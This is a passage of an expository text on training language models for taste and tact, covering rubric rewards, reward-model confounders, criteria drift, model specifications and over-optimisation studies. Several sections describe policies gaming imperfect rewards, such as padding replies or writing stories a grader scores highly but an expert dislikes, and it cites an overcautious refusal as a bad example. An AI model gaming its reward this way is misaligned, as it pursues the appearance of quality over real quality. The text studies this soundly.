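Authors' fame is an example of *confounding*, in which something other than quality affects the label and a model can learn it instead. Length is a common confounder in votes. Suppose a developer wants to teach tact using a forum where people ask how to handle difficult conversations. She forms 1,000 pairs of replies to the same question and labels the one with more votes as better. In 800 pairs, one reply is at least twice as long as the other:

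| Pairs of replies | All pairs | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply won | 560 | 240 |
| Shorter reply won | 240 | 240 |
| About the same length | 200 | 200 |

The longer reply won 70% of the 800 pairs of unequal length. A reward model could therefore do quite well by learning that longer is better, and the policy would learn to pad its replies. To prevent this, the developer can randomly discard 320 of the pairs that the longer reply won, so that the longer reply wins only half of those that remain. A stricter method is to keep only the 200 pairs of similar length.

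After matching, the label records which of two replies of similar length voters preferred, rather than which reply they preferred for any reason. That is the better label if voters took length as a sign of effort, or just noticed long replies more. But some long replies may have won because they took the person's circumstances into account, such as her mother's dementia. The model can still learn from matched pairs that addressing the dementia is better than giving another general tip, but not that it is worth an extra hundred words. Balancing loses much of the same information, since it throws away more than half of the longer replies' wins.

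The developer can't tell from the votes alone how much of the preference for length is justified. To find out, they could ask people to compare a reply with two longer versions, one that is padded and one whose extra words are useful.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* by pairing stories from r/WritingPrompts and using votes to pick the winner. The longer story won 65.25% of the time, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often at each size of length gap. They had also kept only pairs in which the winner was the newer story, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. This left 43,827 pairs for training. A small reward model learned more from these than from 1.03 million pairs without length balancing. The larger set gave it 70% accuracy and a strong preference for longer stories. The comparison somewhat favours balancing, because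 the test pairs were balanced too.

The votes may still reflect other influences, including the tastes of Reddit's users, who are disproportionately male and educated. Fein and colleagues therefore tested their best reward model on new stories written by AI. People preferred the story it scored highest to the one it scored lowest 57% of the time, and preferred the lowest-scored story 41% of the time. So the model had learned some preferences that other readers share, but its scores matched their choices much less often than they matched Reddit votes (78%).

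### Using outcomes instead of opinions

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from what happened later. It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks such as repairing software, and defines an agent's taste as its ability to choose the direction whose advantage appears only in later work. For example, hasty code and clean code may pass the same tests today, but the clean code makes later changes easier.

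Pan and colleagues found such choices in records of agents' past work. Sometimes two attempts at a task were equivalent up to a point, then took different directions, and only one succeeded. They call that point a fork and treat the successful direction as the right answer. They also used single attempts in which an agent took one direction, failed, and then succeeded with another. In both cases, the model under test is given the task, the work up to the fork and a neutral description of each direction, and has to choose between the directions.

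In one question, an agent must repair a language model after someone corrupted the numbers that represent its vocabulary. The agent has noticed that these numbers are too small. It can try a finer range of scaling factors, or retrain the numbers while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Retraining reduced the error much further, although rescaling seems the natural next step.

An AI model proposed 4,657 forks. Four other models removed questions that they could all answer from the wording of the options, and questions whose label they didn't all confirm after reading the full record. The remaining 502 questions form a benchmark called Taste-Bench. Two people reviewed 100 of them, and 170 of their 172 clear judgements agreed with the labels. The reviewers had seen what happened, so this checks the labels but doesn't test whether a person could have chosen correctly in advance.

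GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, answered 59.7% correctly in both orders, compared with 25% for guessing. Newer models have come out since. The average was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, but 21.0% when it would take substantial further work to see which direction was better. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Some of these forks may have been impossible to predict, because a single outcome also depends on luck and on how well the agent carried out its choice. The filters reduce this problem but can't remove it.

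Pan and colleagues also used the forks for training. They told a model with 27 billion weights which direction was better and had it write reasoning that led to that choice. They then trained a copy of the model to produce the same reasoning without the hint. On software tasks it hadn't trained on, the copy's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When each order is counted separately, the copy was right 62.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

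They then gave the trained model's choices as advice to an agent working on 41 new tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, close to the 39.0% it reached when all the advice was right. This is a large gain, but the advice came from forks in earlier attempts at the same tasks, and the trained model only had to choose between two directions, one of which had already worked. Pan and colleagues didn't test random advice, which would have been right half the time. An agent facing a new task would also have to notice the fork and think of the options itself.

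### Found or elicited judgements?

Existing judgements are plentiful, and they come from people acting for their own reasons. A scientist who cites a paper has usually found some use for it, while a paid rater may have little at stake. Existing judgements can also be very cheap to use as labels. Gong and colleagues trained 24 models across eight fields for about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a single high-end chip.

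The main disadvantage of using existing judgements is that the developer didn't control how people made them. Voters see some posts more than others, and early votes make a post more visible, which brings in more votes. Nobody can go back and hide the authors' names or ask the voters what they meant. Existing judgements also cover only what people published and others noticed, so they may be a poor guide to the new things the model being trained writes.

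A developer who asks people for judgements can choose the pairs and improve the labels. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements with a partner and then revise their scores. Some disagreements came from misreadings. Discussing the scores and keeping only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale raised it to 77%, but left 92 pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of those, with a margin of error of about ten points. The labels are probably a better record of expert judgement than citations, but there are too few to rank the models reliably, let alone train one.

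A platform can combine the two approaches by deciding how its users' judgements count. On X, users rate Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a version in which AI drafts the notes and each needs at least five ratings before the system can decide its status. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed training the AI on predicted ratings, which it called "reinforcement learning from community feedback" before Tong's study used the name. The reward would depend on whether a note appeals to people who usually disagree, so a note couldn't score well just by pleasing the larger side.

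Developers without such a platform can train on judgements people have already made and collect a smaller set of new ones as a check. The new judgements should be of the trained model's own outputs and include pairs in which the suspected confounder favours the worse reply. If the suspected confounder is length, for example, a pair could contain a short, considerate reply and a long, careless one.

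## Giving criteria, reasons and critiques in words

A vote or a citation records what people preferred but not why. People can usually give part of the reason, even for a quality they can't define. Developers can put such reasons into criteria for an AI judge to score by, or into a public document describing the behaviour they want. They can also ask an expert to comment on particular outputs.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

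A rubric that guides training has to yield a number for every answer the policy writes. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate rubric for each request. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a judge can answer yes or no from the answer alone. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall is a mistake to avoid, worded so that "yes" still means the answer is good. An AI judge then checks the criteria one by one:

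reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose the request is for a note from a colleague to the woman whose father, Robert, walked out when she was six. The policy writes two replies:

> **First:** I was so sorry to hear about Robert's death. He was plainly a devoted father. Let me know if you need anything.
>
> **Second:** I was sorry to hear that your father has died. I'll run Thursday's meeting, and I've told the client your report will be late.

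A short rubric might score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the writer is sorry about the death | 1.0 (essential) | yes | yes |
| Avoids praising him as a father | 0.9 (pitfall) | no | yes |
| Avoids mentioning that he left the family | 0.9 (pitfall) | yes | yes |
| Offers help with something specific | 0.7 (important) | no | yes |
| Mentions Robert by name | 0.3 (optional) | yes | no |
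| **Reward** | 3.8 in total | 2.2 / 3.8 = 0.58 | 3.5 / 3.8 = 0.92 |

Training would make notes like the second more likely, as the developer wants. But adding up points is a poor model of tact, because one wrong sentence can spoil a note however much else it gets right. A note that names Robert, offers specific help and calls him a devoted father gets 2.9 out of 3.8, or 0.76. A note that only says the writer is sorry gets 2.8, or 0.74, yet most people would much rather receive it. The developer could give the pitfall a much larger weight, but would have to guess how large for every request.

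Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, so that one bad sentence could lead to a low score even if the rest was good. This method worked best overall, but nobody can see exactly how the judge arrived at a score.

They tested both versions by training a small model on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same for science. Compared with training on scores from a judge without a rubric, the best rubric version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test in which physicians wrote the marking criteria, and up to 7% on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

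A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics. A model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench. Training with AI-written rubrics worked about as well (35.9%) when the AI saw a reference answer while writing them, but the score was 32.0% when it didn't. Gunjal and colleagues describe even this weakest rubric method as significantly better than having a judge compare each answer directly with the reference, but that simpler method scored 31.7%, 0.3 points lower. Much of the rubrics' benefit seems to come from having a good answer to work from.

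Medical advice also suits rubrics unusually well, since much of a good answer is a list of required facts. Chen, Dong and colleagues gave seven AI judges a rubric for choosing between pieces of writing, and it made almost no difference on average.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric written from the request alone tends to cover what any decent answer would include. Once the model being trained can write decent answers, most of them meet most of the criteria and get similar scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an ICLR 2026 paper, argues that errors in the reward do the most harm among these high-scoring answers.

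Their argument starts from the formula behind DPO, in which the factor exp(*r*/β) makes answers with high scores count for vastly more than the rest. Let the score *u* be an answer's percentile among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1, according to the reward. Let *q*(*u*) be the true percentile of the answer that the reward puts at *u*. The chance that the trained policy's answer is better than one of the starting model's is then:

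win rate = ∫ *q*(*u*) exp(*u*/β) d*u* / ∫ exp(*u*/β) d*u*

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. With β at 0.1, the formula weights the highest-scoring answer about 22,000 times as heavily as the lowest, and about 63% of what the trained policy writes comes from the tenth of answers that the reward scores highest. If the reward ranks every answer correctly, the win rate is 90%. If it ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the win rate falls only to 89.8%, but if it reverses the better half instead, the win rate falls to 60%.

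The theory assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that the reward treats equally good answers alike. Real reward models often break the second assumption, for instance by preferring the longer of two equally good answers. Even so, the main conclusion seems to hold. A developer gains little from a rubric that catches terrible answers but can't tell the best ones apart.

Zhang and colleagues therefore build rubrics by comparing strong answers:

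1. Have a language model write a first rubric from the request.
2. Collect answers to the request from models stronger than the policy.
3. Score them with the current rubric and take the top two.
4. Ask the language model what distinguishes the two, and have it add or sharpen criteria accordingly.
5. Go back to step 3 with the new rubric.

For the condolence note, a third reply might match the second except that it begins "I was sorry to hear that your father has died, however mixed your feelings must be." It meets the same criteria, so it also gets 0.92. Comparing the two could suggest a new pitfall, "avoids guessing how she feels about him", with a weight of 0.9. The second reply would then score 0.94 and the third 0.74. In one of the paper's medical cases, two good answers about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until the model added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only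 one answer mentioned.

According to the instructions for writing the first rubric, each criterion should test one thing, and the same mistake shouldn't be penalized twice. A criterion should also contain the information the judge needs to check an answer, so "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "mentions the capital of Canada". The model should fail about half the criteria. If every answer passes all of them, every answer gets the same score, and training can't reward better answers over worse ones.

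The table shows the win rates of a model with 8 billion weights after training on different rubrics. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, which used a wider range of strong models. The win rates are against another version of the same model that had already gone through further training.

| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance |
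|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four pairs of great, varied answers | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

Better and more varied answers produced better rubrics. With longer training, models trained on a first-draft rubric, or on one refined on a single pair, peaked early, then quickly got worse. Models trained on rubrics refined repeatedly on great, varied answers kept performing well for much longer. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won, so the win rates mostly measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence, because physicians wrote its criteria. Simply fine-tuning the model on two great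 answers per request gave a win rate of 25.8% in health, which beats the first-draft rubric and nearly matches the rubric refined on one great pair.

Even the refined rubrics were less accurate at comparing two strong answers than two weak ones. With two strong answers, the first-draft rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the rubric refined on four great pairs agreed 49.2% of the time. (Ties count as wrong, so these rates aren't worse than guessing.) With two weak answers, the same rubrics agreed 66.2% and 68.9% of the time.

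It is also unclear how much the method would help with tact. Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort the changes to the health rubrics by type, and only 0.5% concerned tone or the quality of communication. A model that compares two strong medical answers mostly finds missing facts and justifications. It might comment on tone more often if the task were writing condolence notes, but nobody has tried this.

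### Combining opinions with checks

Some targets are partly checkable. A web page, for example, has to load and its buttons have to work, whatever people think of its design. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining rewards for checkable qualities with rewards for qualities that need judgment did better than using either alone.

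A study of what its authors call code aesthetics shows how this can work. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, trained models to write web pages that look good and also work. The reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

reward = *w*₁ × execution + *w*₂ × appearance + *w*₃ × interaction

For execution, a program checks the page's basic syntax and returns 1 or −1. If the page passes, GPT-5 scores a screenshot on how well it fits the request, how well it uses visual elements, and whether the layout is coherent. An agent based on GPT-4o also opens the page, lists the most important interactions, and tries them. The page earns a point for each one it responds to properly. Without this interaction test, a policy could score well with an attractive page that doesn't respond to clicks.

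After fine-tuning on 358,000 examples and then training on this reward, a model with 4 billion weights beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the team's own benchmark, OpenDesign, and roughly matched open models more than a hundred times its size. But OpenDesign scores pages with the same two agents that supplied the appearance and interaction rewards, so the model had in effect been trained to score well on it. Xiao and colleagues did compare the benchmark with human evaluators and with the rankings on Design Arena, a site where people vote on designs. The model also improved on a separate benchmark for charts.

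The judge's instructions list, under visual elements, the effective use of modern features "such as lighting, transparency, and gradients". A designer who prefers plain pages would lose points. These features are also a fashion, so a model trained this way will probably keep producing gradients after people tire of them. Because the preference is written down, people can at least object to it.

### Criteria that change during grading

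All this assumes that people know their criteria before they start, which is only partly true. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this problem *criteria drift*.

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool for people who write prompts for AI systems. It suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one. The user marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine professionals who tried it kept adding and redefining criteria as they graded, and some went back to change earlier grades. Even those who graded a few outputs before writing any criteria kept revising their criteria afterwards. The researchers conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs.

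That study had only nine participants, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same behaviour. Its participants tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. The paper raises the question of whether they had discovered standards they already held or were just reacting to the outputs in front of them.

If the first batch of condolence notes is full of exclamation marks, a grader will probably add a criterion against them. That criterion will be useless with a model that never writes exclamation marks, since every note will pass. A criterion against guessing at the daughter's feelings is more likely to stay useful with other models. A developer can check whether a new criterion still separates the notes people like from the ones they don't when a different model writes them.

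Drift also means that early and late grades may follow different standards. When a rubric changes, someone should regrade at least a sample of the earlier outputs. Otherwise, a reward model trained on all the grades will learn a standard that no grader held, a mixture of the old and new ones.

### Specifications and their examples

A rubric like the one for the condolence note covers one request. Developers of general-purpose assistants also publish behaviour specifications, which cover everything the model does. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write these specifications, so most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves.

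In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI describes two tools that its Model Spec uses for cases that no rule settles. One is the *decision rubric*, a list of considerations to balance. Unlike a scoring rubric, it has no weights and produces no score. For example, a model acting on somebody's behalf should balance getting the job done quickly against avoiding irreversible steps and unpleasant surprises and keeping its actions in proportion to the goal.

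The other device is the short example, which usually shows one good and one bad answer to a difficult request. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. In the good answer, the assistant mentions the heavy regulation and proceeds with the plan, while in the bad one it insists on discussing the ethics of tobacco first. Like near misses, such pairs show where the boundary lies. OpenAI also wants the examples to model the right tone and style, which it admits "can be difficult to convey in prose". It uses few examples and tries to pick the most informative.

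OpenAI has a good test for whether a passage of the Spec is specific enough. One reader should be able to answer a realistic request in a way that a second reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the passage. "Be honest" fails this test because it doesn't settle what to do when honesty and warmth conflict. The Spec's more specific guidance is to be polite but avoid white lies that would amount to sycophancy.

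On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it did this because models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The update also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. An earlier version, introduced in OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, had a section called "Be approachable" on the model's warm and empathetic default manner, and another on formatting. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer.

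Some defaults are still firm. A user can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses the user would like it. The Spec also has new guidance on following social norms and on using context such as earlier conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

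Dropping the style rules is a sensible response to evidence that people can't write down much of what they like about prose. But it leaves anyone who finds the model's prose cloying with fewer lines in the document to point to. If the document doesn't determine the model's style, users' reactions and OpenAI's training data will, and outsiders can't inspect those.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several independent reasons favour the same reply. Suppose an example contrasted a good condolence note with one that was curt, misspelled Robert's name and called him a devoted father. Everyone would agree about which was better, but nobody could tell whether calling him a devoted father would have been a mistake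 on its own. The examples OpenAI described in March were supposed to avoid this problem.

Mowshowitz also objects that the style guidance OpenAI removed included sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which he says were never matters of style. I think he is right, at least about tact, because kindness affects what a person decides to say as well as how they phrase it. But one of the five new values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, so the idea survives in more formal language.

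### Explicit guidance or cultivated judgement

Anthropic leans further away from rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare giving a model clear rules with cultivating judgement that it can apply in context. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But they don't cover every case, and a model that follows them rigidly will sometimes defeat their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers judgement and explains the rules it does impose. It reserves firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, where the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation.

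Askell and Carlsmith also worry about what a model infers from a rule. Suppose developers train it to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act that way in other situations. A later section describes experiments on whether models generalise like this.

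OpenAI argues that a model needs more specific guidance than "be helpful and safe", however clever it is. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but it doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values people disagree about. If "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, the model would make those trade-offs alone, and the public would have nothing definite to debate. OpenAI also points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, so specific guidance makes its behaviour more consistent.

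The companies differ less than this suggests. OpenAI accepts that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters, and Anthropic has some absolute prohibitions. They also write for different readers. OpenAI's Model Spec is mainly for people, who need to know what to expect and what to complain about, while Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude.

Anthropic's own conditions for using rules mostly don't apply to tact. A clumsy condolence note does limited damage, and the right wording depends heavily on the circumstances, so judgement supported by a few examples of hard cases is the better choice. OpenAI's argument is stronger where tact overlaps with honesty, such as in deciding whether to tell a white lie, because people disagree about the answer and deserve to know which one the developer chose.

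### Learning from an expert's comments

Critiquing an output is easier for an expert than writing a rubric. An editor who can't define good dialogue may still be able to say that the sister in a story explains too much. The developer then needs a way to turn comments on a few outputs into a reward for all outputs.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks. One small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and a stronger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for AI safety experiments. The "expert" was in each case a more capable Claude model, which wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score. Each policy also had a grader of about its own strength, and the question was how well the grader could learn to stand in for the expert:

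1. Collect the expert's critiques of the policy's outputs.
2. Fine-tune the grader to write similar critiques and scores.
3. Train the policy on the grader's scores for a few hundred steps.
4. Collect critiques of the policy's new outputs, update the grader, and continue.

To set a ceiling for comparison, Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows the share of that gain each method achieved and how many fewer expert judgements it needed.

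| How the grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric in its prompt, based on the expert's critiques | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a smaller set of critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a larger set of critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

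The rubrics helped with stories at first, but rewriting them in later rounds added little. For research plans, they did no better than the plain instructions. So the critiques contained much that the rubrics drawn from them did not, and the grader could learn it only through changes to its weights. In Spangher's study, short descriptions of stories also kept much of what written criteria missed.

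The expert's written critiques were more useful for training the grader than the expert's scores. For stories, a grader trained on scores alone had as much data as the critique-based version that used the most data, but within 200 steps of each update the policy was producing stories that the grader scored highly and the expert disliked. A grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

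Ye and Benton's results call for caution because they ran each method only once or twice, and the results varied between runs. More seriously, no human expert took part. The Claude model wrote out its reasons before it chose a score, so its critiques may well explain its scores. A human editor, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, may react first and find reasons afterwards. Critiques from such an editor could teach the grader a theory of good fiction that the editor's choices don't follow. To check for this, a developer could ask the editor to pick the better story in each of several new pairs, without giving reasons, and see whether the grader predicts the choices.

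Writing the critiques would also take considerable time. Ten times fewer than 100,000 is still about 10,000 critiques, and at ten minutes each, one expert would need about ten months of full-time work to write them.

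## Finding out what a reward model really rewards

A reward model learns whatever predicts the judgements in its training data. This includes the taste the developer wanted, but also cues that tend to go with it, such as length, confidence or tidy formatting. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes rather than universities early in the alphabet. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training, however, treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

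A misleading cue does limited harm while the reward model only ranks texts like those it learned from. It does much more once a developer trains a policy on the scores, since the policy can produce more of the cue than any text in the data. Suppose people compared condolence notes of 50 to 150 words and preferred the longer ones, which had room for a particular memory. The reward model learned to give one point per hundred words. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

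| Length of the note | Reward model's score | How much readers like it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 words | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 words | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 300 words | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 600 words | 6.0 | −0.5 |

The reward model correctly ranks all the notes of up to 150 words. But training rewards the policy for writing even longer notes, and by 600 words the score has quadrupled while readers would rather have had no note. This is *over-optimisation*, which means training so hard towards an imperfect score that the score rises while real quality falls.

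### Measuring over-optimisation

Developers had often seen this happen, but measuring it takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these pairs, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

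They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n*, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. To measure how far this moved the output from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) over the policy's answers. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

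best-of-*n*: gain = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (α − β × ln *d*)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data (this β isn't the one in the drift penalty). For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.83 and the best of 150 gains 1.00. The gain then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000, while the small reward model's own score for the winner keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

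Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did hardly better than guessing. Surprisingly, the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from that model. It worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the reward model explains some of the shortfall. If these errors vary as much as true quality does, a note that scores two points above average will on average be only one point better. But ordinary noise slows improvement and never reverses it, so the decline must have another cause, such as a cue that stops correlating with quality outside the range of the training data.

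Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that much the same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. Smaller models exaggerated length more. Correcting for length, the most obvious cue, didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

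More data improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about a quarter. The distance a policy can safely move also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the researchers made the labels noisy, as human labels are, the logarithm itself fitted the gain about as well as its square root did. Returns diminish fast under either fit, so a developer who already has plenty of comparisons may do better to look for misleading cues than to buy more comparisons.

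All of these studies used a model as the judge, so they show how one model's preferences get lost when another model imitates them. The curve for human taste could peak earlier or later.

### Loss of variety

Training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show a model telling the same joke, about a coffee that got mugged, all five times it was asked for a joke about coffee.

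They trace part of the problem to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The answer that a pretrained model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They describe this bias as an extra term in the score:

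score = true quality + α × ln(probability under the starting model)

With the usual drift penalty, the ideal trained policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to:

(probability under the starting model)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Here α is the strength of the bias and β is the strength of the penalty. When two answers are equally good, a slight bias toward the familiar makes training favor the one the starting model was already more likely to give. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the starting model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5, and the split after training is 88% to 12%.

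The data showed a clear bias, but the answers in each pair matched only on correctness. Familiar wording can also be clearer, which is a good reason to call an answer more helpful. So α probably measures some real quality along with the bias.

The loss of variety is easy to see in fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of human stories, mostly from *The New Yorker*, to four successive versions of one model and compared its continuations with the originals. Before any fine-tuning, the model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did, so some narrowing was welcome. After fine-tuning it varied 0.84 times as much as theirs, and after preference training about half as much. Sentences showing conflict fell to about 7.5%, against 20% in the originals, while emotionally neutral ones rose to 45%, against 29%. The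 model also continued *New Yorker* stories and amateur stories in almost the same style. No readers took part, so these figures don't show how dull the stories felt.

Raters' bias can't explain all of this, since much of the narrowing came before preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared two versions of a smaller model. The one fine-tuned on the output of just two other AI models lost 62% of its variety in meaning at that stage, and only 4% more in preference training. The one fine-tuned on more mixed sources lost 38% and then 23%. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found very similar answers after the first stage of fine-tuning. But results vary, and the data seem to matter as much as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave a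 model either too uniform or too varied, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training then reduced it.

A character called Elias, often a lighthouse keeper, keeps appearing in AI stories, and the rater theory doesn't explain this well. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that the name is uncommon in literature and on the web, so a preference for familiar text should have made it rarer. Of the 78,958 stories in one open model's post-training data, fewer than 4% contained Elias or any of the other telltale words. The researchers suspect that training may favour the most inoffensive stories, but they haven't tested this.

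Pairwise comparison is poorly suited to catching a loss of variety. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, although their variety in meaning had fallen by 63%. A person who compares two stories can't tell whether one of them resembles dozens of others the same model has written. Somebody has to read many answers to the same request together to notice the repetition.

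Users can recover some variety by changing the request, although this doesn't fix the reward model. *Verbalized Sampling* tests asking for, say, five jokes along with the probability of each. Across poems, stories and jokes, this raised a measure of variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for five at once. The variety score was 30.0 for single requests, 58.8 for a plain list and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. For stories, adding probabilities helped more, and people who rated the variety of stories saw almost no benefit from the plain list.

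### Testing the scores

The easiest and most common check is whether the reward model agrees with people on pairs kept out of training. Poor agreement is reason enough to reject a reward model, but a flawed model can also agree well. The model that rewarded condolence notes for each extra word would have agreed with people on every unseen pair of notes between 50 and 150 words long. Some of the test pairs should therefore come from the policy after training, when its notes have started to get longer. The developer should also calculate selection regret on those pairs.

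The next check uses pairs of replies that match on a suspected cue, such as length. On the 1,000 pairs of forum replies in the earlier example, a reward model that scored replies only on length would be right 66% of the time. It would be right on 50% of the 200 pairs of similar length, and on none of the 240 pairs where the shorter reply won. A developer can also make matched pairs by editing a reply. If adding headings raises its score but readers don't like it any better, the model is rewarding the headings themselves.

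Matching works only for cues that somebody thought of, so people should also read the highest-scoring outputs. Training will make these more common, and *Chasing the Tail* found that errors among them do the most harm. A simple check, based on the best-of-*n* experiment, uses fifty requests. For each one, people choose between the highest-scoring of 10 answers and the highest-scoring of 1,000, without seeing the scores. If they prefer the answers selected from 10, optimisation has already gone too far. Reading the fifty answers selected from 1,000 in one sitting may also reveal repetition, such as the same opening line in thirty of them.

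### Translating a reward model into words

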